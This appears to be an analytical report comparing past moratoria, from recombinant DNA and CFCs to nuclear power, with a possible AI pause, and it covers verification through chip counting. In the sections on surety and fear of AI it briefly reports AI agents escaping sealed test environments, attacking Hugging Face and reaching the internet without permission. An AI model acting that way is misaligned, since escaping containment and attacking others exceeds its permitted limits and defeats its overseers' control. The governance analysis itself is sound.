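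In 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others gave *E. coli* a gene for resistance to an antibiotic. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to consider the risks, and the Academy turned to Paul Berg. In July 1974 *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, signed by Berg, David Baltimore, Boyer, Cohen and others, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The signatories conceded that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They included people leading the field they wanted to halt.

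Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present. They decided, though not unanimously, to resume the research under strict rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued those rules as guidelines in June 1976. Riskier experiments needed more precautions, up to airlocks, protective clothing and exit showers. Some experiments also required bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

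The original halt lasted seven months, and scientists then waited another sixteen for official rules. That was nearly too long for an agreement based on goodwill. Donald Fredrickson, then director of NIH, recalled in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that by the spring of 1976 the voluntary agreements were "losing their hold on the scientists". He knew that someone might sue if he issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental review, but he did so because he thought waiting would be worse.

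The NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA were not law, but NIH funded the vast majority of the research and could stop funding anyone who broke them. Other federal agencies adopted them too, and most companies followed them voluntarily. Congress considered a dozen bills and passed none. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) describes the proposals, which ranged from licensing laboratories to stopping all the research until someone had assessed the risks.

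Loosening the rules took longer than writing them. Fredrickson thought they needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had not consulted enough experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines had no procedure for changing them. Opponents of the research demanded hearings and went to court, and a revised version took effect only in January 1979. NIH then relaxed the rules quickly. About 80 percent of studies used the standard strain. Johnson records that NIH lowered the precautions for it in January 1980 and exempted it from the guidelines in July 1981. NIH kept the remaining rules mandatory for the institutions it funded.

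Officials loosened the rules because researchers learned about the risk while the rules were in force. Most experiments could go ahead at some level of precaution, and years passed without an accident. A halt on all experiments would have produced much less evidence, and officials would have had less reason to end it.

The moratorium covered open research by scientists who shared journals, conferences and funders. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) compares Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, which governments organised and which took effect a month later. In June 1982 NIH's advisory committee considered forbidding the use of recombinant DNA in biological weapons, but decided that the convention already covered it. The Soviet Union was secretly violating the convention at the time.

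### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research changes what a virus or other microbe can do, for example to learn how a pandemic might start. In 2012 two groups caused alarm by making H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. That led to a year-long moratorium on H5N1 research, according to Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*.

The US government imposed a broader halt on 17 October 2014. It stopped releasing money for experiments that would make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or help them spread through the air among mammals. The halt would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*. BioCentury's *U.S. calls pathogen research timeout* (2014) reported that officials expected to finish in 2015.

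The US government lifted its pause on funding gain-of-function research on 19 December 2017, after 38 months, at least two years longer than planned. Under the framework that replaced it, described in NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017), the health department reviews proposals involving enhanced pandemic pathogens before it funds them. Some scientists were relieved and planned to resume their experiments. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that others still wanted to know how researchers should publish the results responsibly.

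Barnett counted the first halt on gain-of-function research as a moratorium that officials lifted quickly, but a similar halt has since been imposed. COVID-19 revived the argument over this research, because many people suspected that the virus had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. On 5 May 2025 President Trump ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in China and in other countries without adequate oversight. He also told agencies to suspend such work in the United States until officials had written a stricter policy, which was due within 120 days. Like the first halt, this one relied mainly on federal funding and was due to end when officials agreed on new rules.

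### Cloning and edited embryos

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal money for cloning humans and asked private researchers to hold off. Dozens of countries have since outlawed reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it. The UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning in 2005. There is still no good evidence that anyone has cloned a person.

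Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an embryo so that the resulting person can pass the change on. It became practical after scientists developed the editing tool CRISPR in 2012. *Trust in Science* describes how researchers then followed the pattern of the 1970s, with informal discussions, a published call for a ban and a larger conference. Berg and David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, joined one of the appeals in 2015. More than 70 countries now prohibit using edited embryos to start a pregnancy.

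The known violation became public in November 2018, when the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, working in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited in an attempt to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese rules already forbade this but carried no serious penalty. Scientists in China and abroad condemned the experiment. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. In 2021 China made it a crime to implant edited or cloned human embryos.

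China punished its own scientist, He Jiankui, for breaking a norm it shared with its rivals, which is mildly encouraging. But no official stopped the experiment before the girls were born. It became public because a journalist noticed the trial's registration and He Jiankui then announced the results. A small team that did neither might have gone unnoticed for years.

Bans on human cloning and embryo editing have lasted partly because people give up little by obeying them. Few people want to clone a child, and most couples who carry a genetic disease can screen their embryos instead of editing them. The bans are also hard to overturn with evidence, since nobody can show that an edited baby will be healthy without making one. In the United States, a temporary measure has become close to permanent. In December 2015, Congress used an annual spending law to stop the Food and Drug Administration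 from considering applications to edit embryos for pregnancy, and it has kept renewing the clause, which would otherwise expire.

### Geoengineering and vaccine trials

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which people could have profited from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching the literature, then picked promising ones, so the collection has the same selection bias as Maas's list. Jeffrey Heninger wrote the project's three case studies, on geoengineering, vaccine trials and nuclear power.

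The geoengineering study concerns spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. But a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. The gain to a single country is the relevant figure for forecasting, because it measures how tempted any one government has been.

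Climate scientists did the most to hold back research on solar geoengineering. Until 2006 they treated it as taboo and published one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric chemist, then broke the taboo, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year. But most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, funding agencies seldom paid for research on it, and environmental groups campaigned against the two outdoor experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010, neither of which took place. Governments will not use the method without knowing its risks, which nobody can measure without experiments. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026) reports that many US state legislatures also considered bills between 2024 and 2026 to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use.

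In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is much faster than waiting for them to catch it. About 38,000 people volunteered for such trials for COVID-19, but the first one happened only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts' *Vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that earlier trials could have saved two months. It attributes two months' share of the pandemic's US toll to the delay, or about 100,000 deaths and $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion of an estimated $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months.

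That estimate is probably too high. When the same study compares deaths before and after vaccines became available, it finds that two months would have saved only about 20,000 American lives. The study also assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, although it says that preparation takes at least eight months and usually more than a year. The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* reports a separate estimate of one to eight months saved. Even the lower estimates imply a large loss of life.

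The drug companies had billions of dollars to gain from speed, but ethics committees had to approve the trials. Congress required such committees in 1974, after revelations that American researchers had mistreated patients. Committees get blamed for approving harmful studies but get little credit for approving brilliant ones, and nobody can appeal their decisions. AI Impacts thinks these conditions explain much of the committees' caution. If a government put a similar body in charge of AI training, that body would probably be slow to approve anything, however much money the delays cost the companies.

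### Nuclear power

The United States never banned new nuclear plants, but for decades companies hardly built any. According to AI Impacts's (2023) case study of nuclear power, the only reactors that companies started after 1978 and completed were Vogtle 3 and 4, begun in 2013. Activists had stopped individual plants since the early 1960s but could not defeat the industry nationally. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, however, kept adding safety rules, sometimes while companies were still building a plant. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much.

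To estimate what the United States gave up, AI Impacts supposes that nuclear plants under less expensive regulation had replaced a fifth of the country's electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power cost $20 less per megawatt-hour than coal, replacing coal would save $16 billion a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. Replacing natural gas, which has taken over from much American coal, would save almost no money and prevent about 2,000 deaths. Regulation doesn't explain the whole stall, because slower growth in electricity demand and high interest rates also discouraged builders.

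Other governments openly decided to shut down their nuclear plants. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany ordered a three-month halt at its older reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then decided to close all its reactors, and shut the last in April 2023. Closing the first half of its plants cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and caused roughly 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima but has since restarted some. The same accident can therefore lead to either a long pause or a permanent ban.

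The long stall may be ending. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), a critical account, reports that AI companies want five to fifty more gigawatts of nuclear power by 2028 and are pressing for faster construction. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner plans to restart. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and Belgium's parliament repealed the country's phase-out law. But reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop, and a large one produces only about a gigawatt, so it is too early to say whether the United States will build many.

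Nuclear power's benefits were spread thinly over millions of electricity customers, few of whom would lobby for it. Serious opposition to the nuclear rules came after a few rich companies badly wanted the power. An AI pause would face such companies from its first day.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws several lessons from the three cases. Strong social norms can stop a profitable technology, especially when regulators back them. Scientists have the most influence early on, before many people have built careers in the field. Opponents can cite a memorable accident for decades. Limits on using a technology also slow its development, because builders usually learn to make things cheaper by making more of them. These lessons are tentative, and AI Impacts acknowledges that it often can't tell who would have captured the value. That doubt is serious because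 a company resists much less temptation when the benefits it gives up would have gone to the public rather than to its own profits.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a plausible case that it has not investigated. Companies sold these chemicals for refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and scientists found in the 1970s that they destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production by half within about a decade, and later agreed to phase it out completely. Every UN member has joined the treaty, and countries have eliminated about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting chemicals it controls. David Manheim was right to find this encouraging, but the treaty had unusual advantages.

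The most important factor was that companies could sell something else. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, had opposed early limits, but it was well placed to make substitutes, and a ban would create a market for them. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Governments could also start with a modest cut and deepen it as the substitutes improved.

The treaty also made it costly to stay out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members and, after a few years, could not sell to them either. A country that refused to join therefore lost its main suppliers and customers, and it lost more trade as each new member joined. This reversed the usual problem, in which outsiders profit from everyone else's restraint.

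Poorer countries, which had used few CFCs and wanted refrigerators, got ten extra years to comply with the Montreal Protocol. In 1990 richer countries agreed to create a fund that would pay poorer countries' additional costs. China and India joined the protocol soon afterwards.

Compliance with the Montreal Protocol was imperfect. Russia and some of its neighbours missed the 1996 deadline, and foreign donors then helped pay to close Russian factories. Smugglers sold CFCs in the United States in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell. Scientists detected this violation by sampling the air, without inspecting any factories, so the treaty avoided the conflict between openness and security that Coe and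 Vaynman describe.

Under a wide AI pause, countries could copy the trade rule by selling chips only to members, and copy the fund by giving poorer members access to approved AI systems. Finding a substitute would be harder, because a company that makes frontier models has no equally profitable product to switch to.

### Do moratoria end quickly or never?

The table compares the main cases. The last column covers military or strategic rivalry, not ordinary competition between companies.

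| Restraint | Who imposed it | What happened | Strategic rivalry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists, then NIH | Seven-month halt, then rules that loosened from 1979 | Not in open research |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | US government | 38-month halt, then reviews, then a new halt in 2025 | Little until 2025 |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Many governments | Still in place | No |
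| Heritable genome editing, from 2015 | Scientists and many governments | Still in place, with one known violation | Little |
| Geoengineering | Scientists and campaigners | Research papers since 2006, but no use by governments | No |
| COVID-19 challenge trials | Ethics committees | Delay of a few months | Some |
| New US nuclear plants | Regulators | Few new plants for over 40 years, now under challenge | Little |
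| German nuclear plants, 2011 | German government | Three-month halt, then permanent closure | No |
| CFCs, 1987 | Nearly all governments | Still in place | No |

Barnett's division fits the extreme cases but misses many in between. The moratoria he counted as short left behind rules that lasted far longer than the moratoria did, and one of the moratoria has since returned. American nuclear power had no moratorium, yet it stalled for longer than most technologies under formal bans. Barnett himself thought that strict regulation might stop AI without an explicit ban.

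He counts the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 among his lasting examples, but it fits neither type well because it collapsed before governments agreed to the narrower ban of 1963.

Two conditions seem to separate the halts that ended from those that lasted. The first is whether well-organised people want to resume. Biologists wanted to use recombinant DNA, and companies soon wanted to make insulin with it, while almost nobody lobbies for human cloning. By this measure, an AI pause would probably be short. A reader commenting on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, an essay that uses the nuclear stall as a model for AI, argues that developers can train and sell a model within a year and probably break even a few years later. Strict rules would therefore be harder to pass for AI than for reactors.

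The other condition is what must happen before the halt can end. Officials could end the gain-of-function pause by writing a policy, which took longer than they expected but was within their power. Barnett worried that ending an AI pause would require proof of safety, which nobody may be able to provide if an advanced system can hide its aims. A pause that lasts until regulators write rules will probably run late and then end, while one that lasts until developers prove their systems safe could continue for decades unless a rival forces an end to it. A forecaster could learn a good deal from the wording of the law about which kind of pause to expect.

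Rivalry seldom drove governments' decisions in these cases, because none of the technologies promised one great power a decisive advantage over another. Governments responded differently in the partial exceptions. Russia approved a COVID-19 vaccine in August 2020, before it had completed large trials, but Western regulators did not cut their own trials short. In his order on gain-of-function research, Trump used suspicion of China as a reason for more restraint. But when he loosened nuclear regulation the same month, he complained that two foreign countries had supplied most of the designs for recent reactors.

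These cases show that governments can accept losses of billions of dollars a year, sometimes for decades, to avoid a risk that frightens the public. But officials who restricted cloning or CFCs did not have to answer an argument like President Trump's, that a rival must not develop the technology first. The cases are therefore much better evidence about a country that pauses for its own reasons than about one that believes it is in a race.

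## How AI differs from the past cases, and which way each difference pushes

No government has paused a technology quite like AI, so a forecaster who takes a rate of agreement or cheating from past cases has to adjust it. The adjustment depends on whether each difference makes governments more or less likely to agree to a pause, comply with it and keep it going. Most of the differences make a pause less likely or shorter, but the small number of chip producers helps, and fear of AI might too.

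### The critics of 2026

Christopher LaRoche and Ankit Panda, two specialists in nuclear policy, criticise the analogy between AI and nuclear weapons in a recent *Foreign Affairs* essay, which Minval published in Russian translation. They think the analogy makes the nuclear record look better than it was. Sweden and Switzerland gave up pursuing the bomb because it cost too much, Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, and determined governments such as Pakistan's got the bomb anyway. They also think the world was lucky, because a Soviet submarine came close to using a nuclear torpedo against the US Navy during the Cuban Missile Crisis.

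Luck in avoiding war has little bearing on whether governments sign limits and keep to them. The role of superpower pressure is more relevant. If that pressure did more than inspections to keep smaller countries from getting nuclear weapons, a wide AI pause would probably need Washington and Beijing to agree first and then pressure other countries to join.

LaRoche and Panda want to keep the history as a starting point. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. If they are right, the cases of civilian research and nuclear power deserve more weight than they usually get.

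*The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares how people guard nuclear weapons and AI. The Pentagon uses the word "surety" for keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies, by contrast, make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a sealed test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gibbons concludes that AI needs the same surety as nuclear weapons if it is as dangerous as some experts claim, and she questions whether that is possible. Her doubt applies more to a halt on deployment than to a halt on training, because a company can stop training new models while millions of people keep using the old ones.

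McNamara's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* argues that the debate is sometimes too narrow or selective, and that looking at arms control more broadly can reveal both useful and irrelevant parallels.

### Hatz's defence of the analogy

The fullest defence is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), which reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and policy reports, then followed up their reference lists. She kept only works that were mainly about AI risk or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, examined a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and made recommendations.

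The 43 works use the analogy in four ways. Some study the 1930s and 1940s, when scientists and officials first tried to control nuclear technology. Others borrow ideas about rivalry between great powers. A third group proposes international bodies and treaties, often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The rest draw lessons for domestic safety rules from the regulation of nuclear power.

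Critics say that nuclear technology and AI are too different for nuclear history to help. Hatz answers that most of the benefit does not depend on close similarity. Researchers can borrow concepts such as deterrence, which one group has adapted into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Under this idea, rivals hold back because each could sabotage the other's AI infrastructure. Researchers can also take warning from failed plans, such as the Baruch Plan. The history makes radical proposals easier to discuss, because presidents and prime ministers once heard similar ones. Researchers can learn from the differences too, for example by working out why a copy of the nuclear agency would not suit AI.

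That is a good defence for people who design policies, since they can take one idea from a failed plan, change it and try again. But a forecaster needs to know how often governments did something in similar circumstances. The Baruch Plan might inspire a proposal for international ownership of AI chips, but Beijing is no more likely to accept such an offer because American officials once made one. Green and Armstrong's experiment also suggests that similarity matters for prediction, since the case each expert rated most similar gave better forecasts than all the cases pooled.

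Warnings are more useful to a forecaster than concepts or bold proposals, because the cause of an old failure may still be present. Hatz's selection rules would exclude a work that rejected the analogy and recommended nothing, so her review of 43 works cannot show how many researchers find the analogy convincing. She notes that as AI has advanced, researchers have shifted from comparing it with the 1940s to comparing it with later treaties, and she suspects that the most relevant analogy may change faster than they can publish.

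### Companies and their customers

Private companies build most frontier AI, whereas governments built nuclear weapons and still control them. LaRoche and Panda think the companies move faster than governments can regulate them. Company executives also answer to investors, who would lose money in a pause and would lobby to prevent it or end it early. Nvidia's campaign against chip controls suggests how hard they would lobby.

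A government may find it easier to watch a company than its own armed forces. The Soviet Union kept a biological weapons programme with more than 50,000 employees secret for years. American AI companies have auditors, competitors and employees who resign in public, so a secret American training run would probably leak sooner, though the same may not be true of a Chinese one. Some of these companies have also asked for limits, while parts of the US government have opposed limits. Gibbons recounts that Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract over its concerns about lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", which the courts have deemed unlawful.

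Private development therefore makes agreement and a long pause slightly less likely, but probably improves American compliance.

The number of customers is a bigger problem. Almost every industry can use AI, while relatively few can use enriched uranium. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI, as a general-purpose technology, is too different from nuclear technology for policy to follow the nuclear model.

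Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that arms control is hardest when outsiders can't easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and the technology has spread widely through the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors then need more access to find a violation, but that access also exposes more secrets, which makes limits difficult to agree on. AI seems to meet both conditions.

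A pause on frontier training would avoid part of this difficulty, because it would leave existing models on sale. Governments could also require companies to do large training runs in separate, declared buildings. A study of the INF Treaty that Hatz reviewed similarly recommends making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart. But separate buildings would not reduce the number of industries waiting for the next model. What those industries lose by waiting would grow every year, so AI's general use lowers the odds of agreement and compliance and shortens a pause. It weakens the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent more than it weakens any other case, because few voters or companies wanted nuclear weapons.

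### A race without a second round

The test ban talks that began in 1958 took almost five years to produce a treaty, longer than ChatGPT has existed. An AI agreement negotiated at that pace would regulate models that were no longer in use. But the Washington naval conference took three months, and the final talks on the 1963 test ban took ten days. The speed of AI development therefore does not rule out an agreement, though it favours simple ones that need no inspectors.

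Rapid progress probably does more harm to compliance. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, thinks the AI powers are better compared to players in Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, than to players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both would gain from cooperating but each fears the other will cheat. Players who face the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly can settle into a stable pattern, as the superpowers did with deterrence, but Kluth doubts that AI is stable enough for this.

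Many past limits held because governments expected that if they cheated, their rivals would too. If a few months of secret AI work could produce a decisive lead, a rival might get no chance to respond. Daley (2026) similarly argues in *Proving the Negative* that rivals have a reason to let each other monitor large training runs if both expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead will last, but that a country has no such reason if it expects its lead to become permanent.

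Nobody knows whether an AI lead would be permanent, though the American lead in nuclear weapons lasted four years. The speed of AI progress makes a short pause more valuable to safety researchers, because 90 days is a long time in a field that changes every month. That speed is a serious disadvantage for a pause of several years, and the battleship treaty's 15 years are a poor guide to such a pause.

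### Files that anyone can copy

Inspectors could weigh a country's chemical weapons and watch their destruction, but nobody can prove that a company has deleted every copy of a model. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a summary of LaRoche and Panda's essay, contrasts bomb materials, which inspectors can track and count, with models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt.

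Training an AI model requires scarce equipment, but a trained model can be copied, so a halt on deployment is much less likely to hold than a halt on training. Vermeer's study for RAND, a research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Of these, a forecaster can use the nuclear cases for a halt on training and the encryption controls for a halt on deployment.

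The distinction isn't perfect, because a developer can start from a published model and improve it with far less compute than the original took. Unpublished models can also be stolen. Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project despite its security, and the philosopher Toby Ord's study of the project, as summarised by Hatz, concludes that key ideas in AI would leak too, leaving a leading developer little time for safety work before its rivals caught up. That counts against a "surgical" pause, in which a country uses its lead to do safety research. It affects a US-China agreement less, because neither side would be relying on a lead.

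### Fear of AI

LaRoche and Panda argue that AI has had no event like Hiroshima, which showed everyone what a nuclear weapon could do. Several companies reported this year that their models had left test environments and reached the internet without permission. The reports alarmed Washington, but the incidents were remote from most people's lives and caused no large-scale damage, so LaRoche and Panda doubt that the incidents will sustain political pressure for controls.

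The lack of a major AI disaster so far probably lowers the odds of an agreement, but by less than it seems. Hiroshima made leaders willing to discuss giving up the bomb, and they still failed to agree. Biologists stopped recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 over a risk that nobody had demonstrated. Governments agreed to restrict CFCs before most people had noticed any harm. The domestic record better supports the idea that disasters matter, since Italy and Germany closed their reactors after accidents abroad. A forecast for AI should therefore include the chance of a serious accident within the forecast period.

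An AI accident might unfold gradually. CISAC's *Today's AI Threat* compares the danger to nuclear winter, the slow cooling that would follow a nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. Gradual damage would be less likely than a sudden accident to frighten governments into acting quickly.

People also disagree about whether AI is dangerous at all, whereas no serious official in 1946 thought the bomb was harmless. In 2023 leading researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024), but President Trump and his advisers mostly treat AI as a race to win. Rivals can sign a treaty for different reasons, as the naval powers did partly to save money, but an agreement will not last long if one party thinks it is giving up something safe and valuable.

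Governments could have much less reason to cheat on a pause if they came to believe that an AI system might escape control and harm the country that built it. The arms control cases have no close parallel, because a nuclear weapon mainly threatens other countries. In Coe and Vaynman's model of cheating, if the forbidden weapon would improve a state's position by 60 units, a deal holds only when at least 44 percent of unfinished attempts are caught. Suppose officials believed that a secretly built system had a one-in-four chance of worsening their position by 60 units instead. The expected gain would fall to 30, and an 11 percent chance of detection would be enough for the deal to hold. If they put the danger at one in three, the expected gain would be 20, and the deal would need no inspections.

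These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that officials weigh risks calmly, that both governments hold the belief, and that each knows the other does. But it shows why arguments about the danger matter for whether governments comply with a pause as well as whether they agree to one. Current disagreement about the danger makes both agreement and compliance less likely.

### Who has the chips

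The concentration of chipmaking helps supporters of a pause, because it lets governments control who gets the most advanced chips. Several proposals Hatz reviewed rely on this. Under one, "Chips for Peace", members would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely and withhold chips and other inputs from countries that stayed out. LaRoche and Panda describe a similar proposal by Haydn Belfield of Google DeepMind, which would let only countries with adequate domestic rules hold powerful chips.

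Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, so radiation detectors cannot find them in a warehouse. Smugglers have already moved some into China, which is also building its own chip industry. Controls on chips would still help enforce a pause, but they will probably become less effective over time.

Concentration could also make an agreement harder to reach. An article in Foreign Affairs estimates that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. If both countries froze their total compute, China would have to accept a ratio of seven to one. Japan abandoned the Washington treaty because it resented a ratio of five to three. A limit on the size of each training run would look fairer because it would be the same for both countries, but the United States could still do seven times as much permitted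 work.

Having few producers therefore improves compliance, at least for some years, and makes a pause last longer. Its effect on whether governments reach an agreement depends on what they decide to cap.

### Counting chips

Much of the optimism about verifying a pause comes from large training runs needing thousands of chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and considered whether the same approach could work for AI that needs this many chips. According to Hatz, Baker concluded that the difficulties might fall to levels that nuclear inspectors have managed before, but only if governments concentrate on things they can check, such as chips, and develop the technical methods and institutions in advance. Baker acknowledges that verification is only one factor in whether countries should pursue a treaty.

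Nuclear verification standards are demanding. American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors carried out about 850 on-site inspections under the INF Treaty (Glaser 2024, *Nuclear Arms Control and Verification*). The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026). The Centre expects an AI treaty to need a hybrid of the existing models.

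*Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda with James McKeon, 2026) says that people working on AI often mix up International Atomic Energy Agency safeguards and arms control inspections. The agency checks whether civilian nuclear material within a country has been diverted, while arms control inspections let rivals check each other's compliance with negotiated limits. A US-China pause would need elements of both, because inspectors would have to look inside civilian data centres on behalf of a rival power.

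Chip counts are useful because training a model takes a roughly predictable amount of arithmetic. Take a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, the one in California's law on frontier models, and assume that each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, which is reasonable for an Nvidia H100. The number of days a training run takes is then

days = 10²⁶ ÷ (number of chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

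The training run takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips. It takes more than ten years on 750, roughly the number that Chinese companies may rent abroad without a license under the November rule. Inspectors could therefore ignore small clusters at first. But if better methods halved the computation needed each year, after three years the 750 chips could produce an equally good model in about 16 months. The International Atomic Energy Agency has used eight kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for one bomb for decades. A benchmark for chips would have to fall every year, and each reduction would bring more civilian data centres under inspection.

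Counting chips would start at the factories, where manufacturers would report the serial number of each one. Owners would then declare where their chips were, and inspectors would check a random sample. Suppose a company claims to have 100,000 chips in a data centre but has moved 1,000 of them elsewhere. Inspectors who look for 300 randomly chosen serial numbers have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing, because 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. These checks would cost little and reveal little confidential information, but they assume that nobody can fake a serial number, and they would not detect chips that a government never declared.

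Inspectors also have to know what the chips are doing. In part of modern training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks, which can look much like serving customers. Daley describes a possible solution in which the United States and China would require companies to declare any training run above a set size, and laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A joint secretariat would compare these records with chip inventories and ask for access when the two did not match. Chips might also use cryptography to prove what they had been doing without revealing training details.

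Since Baker's first study, researchers have worked out verification systems in more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and whistleblower programmes. The layers are largely independent, so a cheat would have to defeat several. Some of the equipment does not exist yet, and nobody has tested the rest against a determined government. A forum post, *If you can't trust then verify*, makes the much stronger claim that we could stop racing whenever we wanted, but bases it on one draft proposal for checking data centres.

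Daley is more pessimistic because solving one problem can worsen another. Usage records reassure a rival but also contain clues about how a company trains its models. If the company hides more, doubts remain, and politicians at home can use those doubts to demand more access. Better AI would help analysts spot violations in the records, but also extract secrets from them.

Limits on how armies use AI would be harder to verify than limits on training. Lin (2025, Texas National Security Review) thinks agreements to restrict AI in nuclear command systems are unlikely, because verification would be daunting even with highly intrusive inspections. Trump and Xi's Shenzhen understanding on human control of military decisions has the same problem. This problem doesn't apply to a cap on training, because inspectors have something physical to look for.

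Even with a good technical verification system, how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a full test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither figure came from a seismologist. Panda and McKeon also think politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they want technical experts to prepare now in case an opportunity comes.

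American and Soviet scientists did this kind of preparation in 1988, when they measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites two years before the limit on underground tests agreed in 1974 took effect. A similar trial in one American and one Chinese data centre would be a much better sign for a pause than another design on paper. Until one happens, Baker's conclusion seems plausible for very large training runs at declared sites over the next few years, and doubtful for smaller or hidden ones.

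### Adjusting for the differences

A feature of AI justifies adjusting a forecast only if the past case lacked it. A forecast based on CFCs already allows for private developers, because private companies made CFCs, and one based on encryption software already allows for copying, because anyone could copy it. The differences also overlap. General use and private ownership both lead to lobbying, and rapid progress and copying both shorten a pause. Cutting a probability by a fifth for each of the six discouraging differences would leave about a quarter of the original and count some of the same problems twice.

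| Difference | Direction | Strength of evidence | Past case it affects most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private developers | Agreement and duration slightly down, American compliance up | Moderate | Soviet germ weapons |
| General economic use | Agreement, compliance and duration down | Fairly strong | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Speed of progress | Duration well down, agreement and compliance down | Strong for duration, weaker for the rest | Battleship treaty |
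| Copyable software | Little effect on a training halt at first, compliance with a deployment halt well down, duration down | Strong | Destruction of chemical weapons |
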